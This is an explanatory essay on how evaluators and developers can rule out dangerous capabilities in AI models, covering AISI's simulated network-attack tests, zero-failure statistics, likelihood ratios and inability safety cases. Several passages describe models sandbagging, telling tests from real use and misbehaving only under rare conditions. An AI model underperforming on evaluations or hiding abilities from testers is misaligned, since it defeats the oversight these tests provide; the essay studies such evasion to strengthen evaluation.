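# Standards of proof for ruling out dangerous capability gains in deployed and updated AI models

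## What has to be shown, and for how long

AI developers and government institutes periodically test the most capable AI models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. Between tests, people keep using the model and developers keep improving and sometimes retraining it, so a reassuring result from March may not describe the system running in June. Ruling out a dangerous capability means showing, to a stated level of confidence, that a model is below a capability threshold, which is the level at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Ruling it in means showing that the model has reached the threshold.

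Evaluators often can neither show that a model has a dangerous capability nor rule it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, records that several developers released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

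### The model and the test

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of connected units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Training adjusts the weights. The developer first pre-trains the model on a very large amount of text, images or audio for weeks or months, then fine-tunes it by training it further on additional data to suit it to a task or make it refuse harmful requests. After that, the weights don't change in ordinary use. The developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, content filters and web access, and outsiders use the combined system.

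A company can release a model to others by selling access while keeping the weights on its own servers, or by publishing the weights for download, after which it cannot recall them. Its own staff can start using the model before release, so a test timed for release comes too late to cover that earlier use. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public, and that outsiders know little about how the companies evaluate them.

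A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that matters for severe harm, which excludes many impressive skills. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The evaluator therefore has to name the harm, the person attempting it and what that person already has. The evaluation measures only ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model's success at a task is weak evidence about when it would attempt the task unprompted.

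The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test of this kind called "The Last Ones", in which a model attacks a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. The evaluators give the model access to the network, direct it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. In April 2026, AISI published the results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32.

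The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded from that result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. The model also failed a simulated attack on industrial control systems in a second network, "Cooling Tower". AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the network.

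### Three claims in one failed attempt

People could use the Cooling Tower failure to support any of these statements, and they often run them together:

- The model did not show the ability in the test.
- The model lacks the ability.
- The model will still lack the ability at the next test.

The test log establishes only whether one version of the model showed the ability with particular prompts, tools and a particular budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that without an account of the elicitation, a capability claim "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training.

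To conclude from this that the model lacks the ability, evaluators need evidence that the test would have brought the ability out if the model had it. The most obvious way for a test to fall short is to give the model too few tokens. AISI finds that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate on its cyber tasks. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator, AISI also found that longer tasks need a larger budget before any success appears. So a model can score zero on a long task that it would sometimes finish with more tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on the two simulated networks, compared seven models and found no budget at which performance levelled off.

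Other evidence, however, suggests that the gains from extra computing level off. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds diminishing returns and a plateau past a certain number of tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes a medical benchmark in AISI's work on which every model levelled off within the standard budget. Extra computing seems to help most where the model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. A score that has stopped rising is much better evidence of inability than one that was still rising when the tokens ran out, and Mythos Preview's scores were still rising at 100 million tokens.

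A bigger budget does not help if the model is "sandbagging", which means underperforming on a test deliberately or because it was trained to. Bengio and colleagues report that sandbagging has appeared in experiments and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can also reproduce exactly the behaviour of a model that lacks the ability being tested. Behavioural tests can therefore establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but they establish an upper bound only on the assumption that the model cooperates. Stronger elicitation does not remove the need for that assumption, though an evaluator able to draw finer distinctions might.

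This is a result about what is possible. It is no evidence that any given model is hiding anything, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about gaps in testing generally: they create uncertainty without proving that a hidden ability exists. Still, the uncertainty is large enough that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged current tests insufficient, in general, to rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues, writing some eight months later, also find it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a particular task. "In general" matters here. If a model barely manages beginner-level hacking after serious elicitation, which is where AISI places the best models of 2024, it would have to be concealing an implausible amount to be near a threshold for autonomous attacks. The trouble starts when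 models get close. (How many failed attempts it takes to support a low success rate is a separate, statistical matter.)

In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the model's weights. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Even if evaluators had proved beyond doubt that the April version could not complete Cooling Tower, their proof would have been out of date within weeks for anyone using the newer one.

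A claim about the next test therefore needs evidence about how the weights, tools and users will change before then, and how much ability each change could add. The validity period of a result is the time, or the amount of change to the model, over which people can still rely on the result. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, and their own survey soon became dated. Using evidence published before December 2025, they listed independent multi-day projects among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had finished an attack that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours, though only in 3 of 10 tries.

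### How a model gains an ability between tests

Gains can arise in four ways, and only some of them involve new weights.

- Users find better ways to use the same model. Bengio and colleagues describe how models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after release. (In that case the ability had been there all along behind a refusal.) Spending more tokens on a task belongs here too.
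- Developers add tools or scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan, keep notes, run programs or browse the web. *Frontier Lag* summarises an observation by the testing organisation Apollo Research that models which fail without such help often succeed with it. AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens to keep its measurements of task length comparable over the years, and AISI states that this understates what the models can do.
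- Developers release an updated model. The two versions of Mythos Preview show how much can change under one name. A successor can bring a bigger jump: in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved its hardest simulated network, while the two later models solved it in every completed run. For GPT-6.2 Astra that was 12 out of 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), though with safeguards off, no security team watching and a setup error that gave the model a head start. Where a company has published the weights, anyone can produce an update by fine-tuning, and nobody is obliged to test it.
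- The system learns in use. Continual learning is change in a system's behaviour from its experience after release, through the text in front of it, stored memory or altered weights. Bengio and colleagues describe long-term memory and learning from users as a key area of development.

Evaluators can partly anticipate what users and tool-builders will get out of a model by trying the best known methods themselves and leaving a safety margin for better ones. This margin is the gap between the score that triggers action and the level thought dangerous, and it has to be wide enough to cover both test error and later gains. The obvious time to retest an updated model is before release, but a system that learns in use has no obvious time for a retest, because no single event separates the system that passed from the one now running.

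### Who has to prove it, and how strongly

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before people accept a claim. The burden of proof determines who must supply that evidence and who loses if it is missing. A criminal court sets a high standard and puts the burden on the prosecution, so the defendant is acquitted if the evidence is unclear. With AI, the burden could fall on a regulator, which would have to show that a model is dangerous before stopping its release, or on a developer, which would have to rule out the danger before releasing it. A developer usually presents its proof as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. If the argument is that the model cannot cause the harm, regardless of its intentions or safeguards, it is called an inability argument.

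In practice the standard is often vague. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Bengio and colleagues find that these frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Unless the law requires otherwise, the same company sets the standard, gathers the evidence and decides whether the evidence meets it.

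Whoever decides can make two mistakes: clearing a dangerous model, or holding back a harmless one. How strict the standard should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has the dangerous capability. Let $D$ be the expected cost of clearing a model that has it, and $H$ the cost of holding back a model that lacks it. Clearing risks a loss of $pD$ and holding back risks $(1-p)H$, so clearing is the better choice only when

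$$p < \frac{H}{H + D}.$$

If clearing a dangerous model is as bad as holding back a safe one, a model can be cleared when $p$, the probability that it is dangerous, is below 50%. If clearing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad, $p$ has to be below 1%, and at 999 times as bad it has to be below 0.1%. Nobody knows the ratio for an engineered pandemic to within a factor of ten, but a rough estimate is enough to see that "more likely than not" is the wrong standard there, though it might be reasonable for a minor nuisance. The burden of proof matters when the evidence is too poor to estimate $p$ precisely. If the limit is 1% and honest experts put $p$ anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, the model is held back if the developer carries the burden and released if the regulator does.

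The formula treats the decision as all or nothing, which it rarely is. Extra safeguards lower $D$ and so make a weaker proof acceptable, and developers took roughly this approach with their 2025 releases. $H$ is not small either. Models that can break into systems can also help repair them, and CSIS cites a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They add that many of the harms would fall on third parties, while a company that delays a release risks losing customers to a less careful rival. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to set the standard too low for everyone else.

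The calculation also has to cover the time until the next test. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of already having the capability and a 2% chance of gaining it before the next test, for a combined probability of about 2.5%. The model meets a 1% limit on the day of the test but exceeds it over the full interval. Repeating the test that day could reduce only the 0.5%. Reducing the 2% would require the developer to test again sooner, restrict changes to the model and its tools, or act at a lower test score.

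## How much a test with no failures proves

Suppose an evaluator gives a model $n$ test prompts and gets no dangerous output. Suppose too that every prompt has the same chance $q$ of producing one, and that the answer to one prompt does not affect the next. How large could $q$ still be? (The letter $p$ stood earlier for the probability that the model has a dangerous capability at all. The rate $q$ is how often the capability shows when someone tries to use it.)

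### The rule of three

The chance of a harmless answer is $1-q$ for one prompt and $(1-q)^n$ for $n$ prompts in a row. By convention, statisticians exclude any rate at which so clean a run would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest rate that survives satisfies $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $q$ is small, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so $q \approx 3/n$. This approximation is a little high for short tests (30% instead of 26% for ten prompts) and nearly exact for long ones.

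Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits the 1983 example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one caused none in its first 167 patients, but under the rule its true risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. Drug-safety staff now use it when a suspected side effect never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory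 requirement.

If an AI model has no failures on 30,000 test prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a million attempts would still produce about 100 successes. The risk this poses depends on who is trying. Someone attacking a computer network can see whether an exploit worked and retry if it didn't, and 10,000 tries at 1 in 10,000 give a 63% chance of at least one success. A novice asking for help with a pathogen can't easily tell the one good answer from the 9,999 bad ones, so the same rate helps them much less.

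The 95% is the chance that a model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would fail this test. It is not the chance that this model's rate is below 1 in 10,000, which also depends on what people knew about the model beforehand. Winkler and colleagues think analysts should include such knowledge in the calculation. In their example, someone expects the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that person should put the chance of a reaction in the next patient at 0.022% and be 95% sure that the true risk is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

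Using a prior works well when people agree on it, but with a small sample the result depends heavily on which prior they choose. Winkler and colleagues themselves show that after ten trials with no failures, standard priors meant to represent complete ignorance give upper limits on the failure rate from almost zero to 24%. Radiologists can base their prior on a long record with similar contrast agents, but a developer and a sceptical regulator may have very different expectations of a new AI model. After ten trials, their conclusions would still mostly reflect those expectations. The rule of three is crude, but neither side can change its result by choosing a convenient prior.

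### Comparing a dangerous rate with an acceptable one

The decision rule in the previous section needed the probability that the model is dangerous, which an upper bound does not supply. A likelihood ratio comes closer. It is the probability of the observed result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if it is acceptable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If a dangerous model fails at rate $q_1$ and an acceptable one at the lower rate $q_0$, then $n$ clean trials have the ratio

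$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after a clean result. If $\Lambda$ is 1, the result provides no evidence about whether the model is dangerous, and if $\Lambda$ is near 0, it is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The acceptable failure rate is set at half the dangerous one. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000, a test with no failures gives a ratio of 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the dangerous one a probability of 44%. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, the same result cuts the odds of the dangerous rate by a factor of more than ten. The table gives the number of trials without a failure that Kaur calculates for several goals, with the acceptable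 rate in each case again half the dangerous one.

| Goal | Dangerous rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Pass a dangerous model less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

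The second row is the rule of three in reverse. Which row a decision requires depends on how bad each of the two mistakes would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers clearing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the last row. The tests need so many prompts partly because it is hard to tell a rate from half that rate. Halving the odds that a model fails on 1 in 100 prompts takes 138 prompts without a failure if the alternative is a rate of 1 in 200, but only 69 if the alternative is a model that never fails.

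Kaur also calculates a practical limit for this kind of testing. With an assumed budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds once the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A budget ten times larger would lower that limit tenfold, and may be feasible for short questions with automatic grading. Long tasks allow far fewer attempts. AISI gave Mythos Preview only ten attempts at The Last Ones, and a model that failed all ten could still have a success rate of 26%.

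Improving how well a test distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones is a much more efficient way to get evidence than making the test longer. Suppose a team of expert attackers, working for as long as it needs, would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the ratio is $0.1/0.9$, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match this at a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000. The quality of the test also depends on how often the attackers succeed against acceptable models. If they succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. If the two rates are equal, a failure provides no evidence.

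These percentages are illustrative, and getting real ones is difficult. An evaluator can estimate the first by running the test on a model known to have the capability. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report results for them. The estimate will be too favourable if the tested model deliberately underperforms and the reference model does not. Estimating the second percentage requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. The evaluator also has to count campaigns instead of prompts, because an expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last, has run one trial.

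Kaur also concludes that above a rate of about 1.3 in 1,000, a clean run of 520 prompts carries more evidence than a run with one harmful output. That is correct when comparing two rates, but at 1 in 100, even a single harmful output is evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would produce about five in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three. This reasoning doesn't apply to whether a model has an ability at all. One verified success shows that it does, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, but no number of failures can show that it doesn't.

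### What developers' tests can support

Kaur applied the same calculations to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. If a dangerous model produces harmful output 1 time in 100, seven of the eight suites are long enough that it would pass each one less than 5% of the time. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, none of the suites is long enough. A model with that rate would get through AdvBench without a single harmful output 59% of the time, and through StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

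The suites do worse at comparing two models. If an update halved the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the improvement would range from 15% to 59%, and reaching the usual 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur took only their lengths from the suites and assumed the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. The 250 prompts counted for XSTest check whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit therefore shows how little certainty tests of this size can give about rare failures, but it does not rank the suites by quality.

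Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, use a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator fixes a threshold success rate, presumes that the model is at or above it, and drops that presumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be improbable at the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the rate is below the threshold, since with too few trials the presumption stands even if the model never succeeds. A test in which the model sometimes succeeds can still meet the standard, but it needs more trials. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with one.

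Their second tool is sequential testing. The evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops as soon as it crosses an upper or lower limit set in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. That reduction cannot apply to the 299-trial test, because a model with a 1% success rate still has a slightly better than 5% chance of getting through 298 trials without a success, so no valid procedure could clear it sooner. The comparison has to be with a larger fixed test that allows an occasional success. The evaluator also has to commit to the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who runs an ordinary test, checks the results as they come in and stops when they look favorable will clear dangerous models more often than the stated 5%.

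The third tool deals with testing many capabilities at once. If an evaluator tests ten capabilities at the 5% level, and the model is in fact at the threshold on all of them, there is about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. For ten of them, that raises the requirement at a 1% threshold from 299 clean trials to about 530 for each capability. The Simes correction is less strict: it ranks the results by strength and relaxes the requirement down the ranking. (A developer that releases a model only if it passes every test needs neither correction for the release decision, because a dangerous model would still have to get through the one test that matters. The corrections are for statements about individual capabilities.)

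Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability had too few trials to support the thresholds their own policy claims implied.

A reported zero can rest on very few trials. In an October 2026 audit, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for a reported zero, or something close to it, from each of eight developers. OpenAI's o3-mini had succeeded in none of 10 attempts at a single task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of four reverse-engineering tasks, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro none of 13 hacking challenges. The claims Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft gave no denominator (Microsoft's was a "0%" rate of self-harm failures),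 and Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral.

The ten o3-mini attempts are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic tested on four tasks with 30 attempts each, the upper bound depends on what counts as a trial. If the tasks are the trials, and are a random sample of all such tasks, the model could still be able to solve up to 53% of them. If the 120 attempts are the trials, the bound is 2.5% per attempt, but this treats 30 attempts at the same task as though they were attempts at 30 different tasks.

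Singh chose the documents because they contained zeros, usually taking the earliest that qualified, so the audit cannot show how common such reporting is. All the documents date from 2025. A developer may also have given the missing denominator elsewhere. But Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers found a similar pattern, with only one result giving both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials.

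### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

Doctors have long known that the reliability of $3/n$ depends on the study behind it. When a study finds no cases of harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. In AI testing, weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model can similarly leave a capability undetected. Even with perfect detection, the calculation for $n$ prompts assumes that the trials are independent, the prompts resemble real use and the model stays the same.

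Test prompts are rarely independent, because writers often produce them in families from a shared template. A model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the family size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 clean prompts then count as roughly 8,800 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900.

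Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce harm but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. The evaluator can fix both problems by writing more varied prompts, or by reporting the correlation and accepting a weaker bound.

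Making test prompts resemble real use is harder. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes that a 60% score on a set of cybersecurity questions predicts a similar score on other questions from the same set, but that people don't draw their real tasks from any such set. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, whereas dangerous-capability tests are mainly about skilled attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attackers' prompts. An attacker who finds one prompt that works will also keep using it rather than pick prompts at random, so the average result over 30,000 other prompts is then irrelevant.

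Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that behave badly only under a condition that is rare in testing and common in use. If the condition comes up in 1 of every 10,000 test prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of never including it, even if it comes up in one of every ten real conversations. Srivastava proves that when the expected number of encounters is this small, no test of inputs and outputs alone can reliably estimate the risk from such models. Choosing prompts adaptively does not raise that number. This is a worst-case result, so it is little evidence of how common such models are. An evaluator who can name the likely conditions in advance can also test under them.

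The need for a fixed model is a more basic limitation. The derivation multiplies $1-q$ by itself $n$ times because one model, with one rate, answered all the prompts, and the bound applies to future use only if that rate still holds. An updated model has its own rate, $q'$. Nothing in the old data limits $q'$, and the evaluator has run zero trials on the new version, for which the rule of three allows any rate up to 100%. More trials on the old version would not help: a million clean prompts would pin down $q$ very precisely and leave $q'$ exactly as open as before. (New tools or better prompting can also raise the rate while the weights stay the same.)

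The contrast agent doesn't have this problem, because patient 168 receives the same chemical as the first 167 did. But Mythos Preview changed between April and May, and the May version could complete the Cooling Tower attack that the April version had failed to complete.

A clean result on the old version is still some evidence about the new one, since the two usually have a lot in common. Winkler and colleagues' method allows for this, and their imagined analyst used the old agent's record to form expectations about the new agent. But how much weight to give the old record depends on how much an update can change, which the test did not measure. Estimating that takes other evidence, such as how far similar updates moved the scores of earlier models. Singh makes the same point about certificates in general. A statistical guarantee on a failure rate covers the period of the assessment, and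 extending it to later operation takes a separate argument about how the system will behave then.

### Putting tests on a timeline

An early attempt to include time came from Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and let the true level of the best AI systems, $y_t$, rise by one per time step. Evaluators have tests for different levels, with a sensitivity $r(y)$ at level $y$, and take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate. Once the true level has passed a threshold $y^*$, the probability that the evaluators have still not noticed is

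$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The probability falls as systems move further past the threshold, because more of the tests above the threshold become relevant. It falls faster when those tests are sensitive.

With the threshold at 5 and equally sensitive tests at every level, a good set of tests detects the crossing half a step late on average. A set a quarter as sensitive detects it 1.5 steps late and misses it altogether just under 10% of the time. If testing is sparser above level 6, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests, the weaker set misses the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold is also in the sparsely tested region, even the better set misses the crossing more than 80% of the time. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

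The numbers are illustrative, and the setup is generous in some respects. It puts all dangers on one scale and leaves out false alarms. Its time steps are units of AI progress, which do not convert neatly into months. Bova and colleagues add to the rule of three a way to calculate how long a system might stay above a threshold before anyone notices, but the calculation assumes that danger rises by one level per step. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous gain before the next test would have to supply evidence for that rate.

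## Arguing that a model is incapable: the UK AI Security Institute's template

Statistics can establish how often a model succeeds on the tasks that testers gave it. To conclude that the model is safe to release, a developer also has to argue that these were the right tasks and that the testers got the most out of the model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the structure of this argument, using cyberattacks as the example. Developers were already making the argument informally whenever they cited weak test results as a reason to release a model. Writing it out makes it easier to find any step that fails.

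*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes them as documents that engineers maintain from the start of development until they decommission the system. The template covers only one kind of risk and one decision, whether to deploy.

### From the harm to the test score

The argument starts with a broad claim that nobody can test directly, such as "this model creates no unacceptable cyber risk". The developer works down from there to claims that a test can settle, either by splitting a claim into parts or by replacing it with a claim about something similar. The developer must separately defend each step by showing that the parts cover the whole claim or that the two things really are alike. Goemans and colleagues call anything that could invalidate a step a "defeater", and they attach the ones they know of to the argument.

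Goemans and colleagues describe the unacceptable harm in words because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk limit. They then divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones that AI might make possible. Because nobody can write tests for attacks that nobody has imagined, the developer instead promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm could outpace the monitoring and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Part of the inability argument therefore depends on how the company behaves after release.

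For conventional attacks, the developer lists routes to harm, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. Only the easiest dangerous routes need testing, since a model that is too weak for these is very probably too weak for harder ones. (This assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models, which is usually but not always true.)

The worked example concerns someone like a data analyst, who has technical skills but knows little about security. This person wants to attack critical national infrastructure, such as a power or water system, and has several weeks and up to $1,000 to do it. The model counts as dangerous if it makes this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", meaning someone with one to three years of professional experience. The table fills in the template for this case. Its two percentages are invented, since Goemans and colleagues give none.

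| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks | The claims below, repeated for every listed route |
| Route to harm | The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level in attacking critical infrastructure | Outside experts confirm that the list includes the easiest dangerous routes |
| Abilities needed | The attacker has to find a vulnerability and then exploit it | Earlier research and expert advice |
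| Proxy tasks | Scores on two sets of hacking exercises, one for each ability, predict success against real systems | Trials with people at both skill levels, and expert judgement |
| Results | The model solves 18% of each set, and apprentices without AI solve 40% | Test logs and independent review |
| Thoroughness | Testers brought out as much ability as this attacker could | A report on the elicitation, transcripts and audits |

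The exercises are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters, so a computer can grade them instantly. The developer would run them in more than one way. Non-experts could attempt them with and without the model, which comes closest to the imagined attack but is slow and expensive. The model could also attempt them alone as an agent, because someone with technical skills might build an agent that hacks better than they do.

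It is hard to defend concluding from exercises that a model could not attack a power station. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, and scoring skills separately may miss what the model could do by combining them. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes months of work on such tests with a team at Anthropic. A task like misleading someone was trivial or impossible depending on how much the person knew. The team also found no defensible way to combine levels of skill in hacking, planning and social engineering into one danger threshold. It switched to more realistic tests of whether a model could sabotage its users' work, and estimated from single interactions what could happen over a year of deployment. Duvenaud said that this still did not settle where to set the thresholds.

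The template's pass mark is also crude. A model that solved 39% of the exercises would satisfy the claim in the table just as well as one that solved 18%, even if the analyst could solve only 5% alone. The claim also concerns only skill, so it would hold for a model that let attackers launch a hundred times as many attacks without making them more skilled. Goemans and colleagues list this as an open problem.

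They also treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. Suppose the conclusion rests on eight claims, the developer is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent. The chance that all eight are true is then only 66%. To be 99% sure of all eight, the developer would have to be almost 99.9% sure of each. (One false claim would not make the model dangerous. It would mean that the argument no longer shows the model to be safe.)

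### Where the template stops being sufficient

AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a post that accompanied the template, calls the argument a good one for systems with low enough capabilities. AISI thinks confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the danger threshold, because doubts about the proxy tasks, the threshold and the elicitation matter more. For more capable systems, the developer would have to add evidence about safeguards against misuse. Even then, it would need some claim of inability, for instance that the model could not cause the harm intentionally.

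In cybersecurity, the strongest models have passed that point. AISI found that in 2025 models first completed expert-level tasks, which typically require at least ten years of experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, reports that some developers' tests no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk. A developer making an inability argument has to prove that its model could not, for example, take down a well-defended power grid. For the strongest models, test scores no longer help to prove this, although they don't prove that any model could do it either.

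### A floor where the argument needs a ceiling

The last row of the table is the weakest part of the argument. A score of 18% shows that the model can solve at least 18% of the exercises, but the argument holds only if the attacker could not get it to solve 40%. Inferring that limit from the score depends entirely on the claim that the testing was thorough.

Goemans and colleagues match the required testing effort to the attacker, so a test for risks from amateurs can be less thorough than one for risks from governments. At the most demanding level, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work helps little and no known technique is likely to bring a large gain. The argument can still fail because other people may keep their best techniques secret, or because a government may have better data for training the model. The suggested remedy for both problems is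 a lower threshold, which helps only if it is low enough to cover the gap between the test results and what the best later effort achieves.

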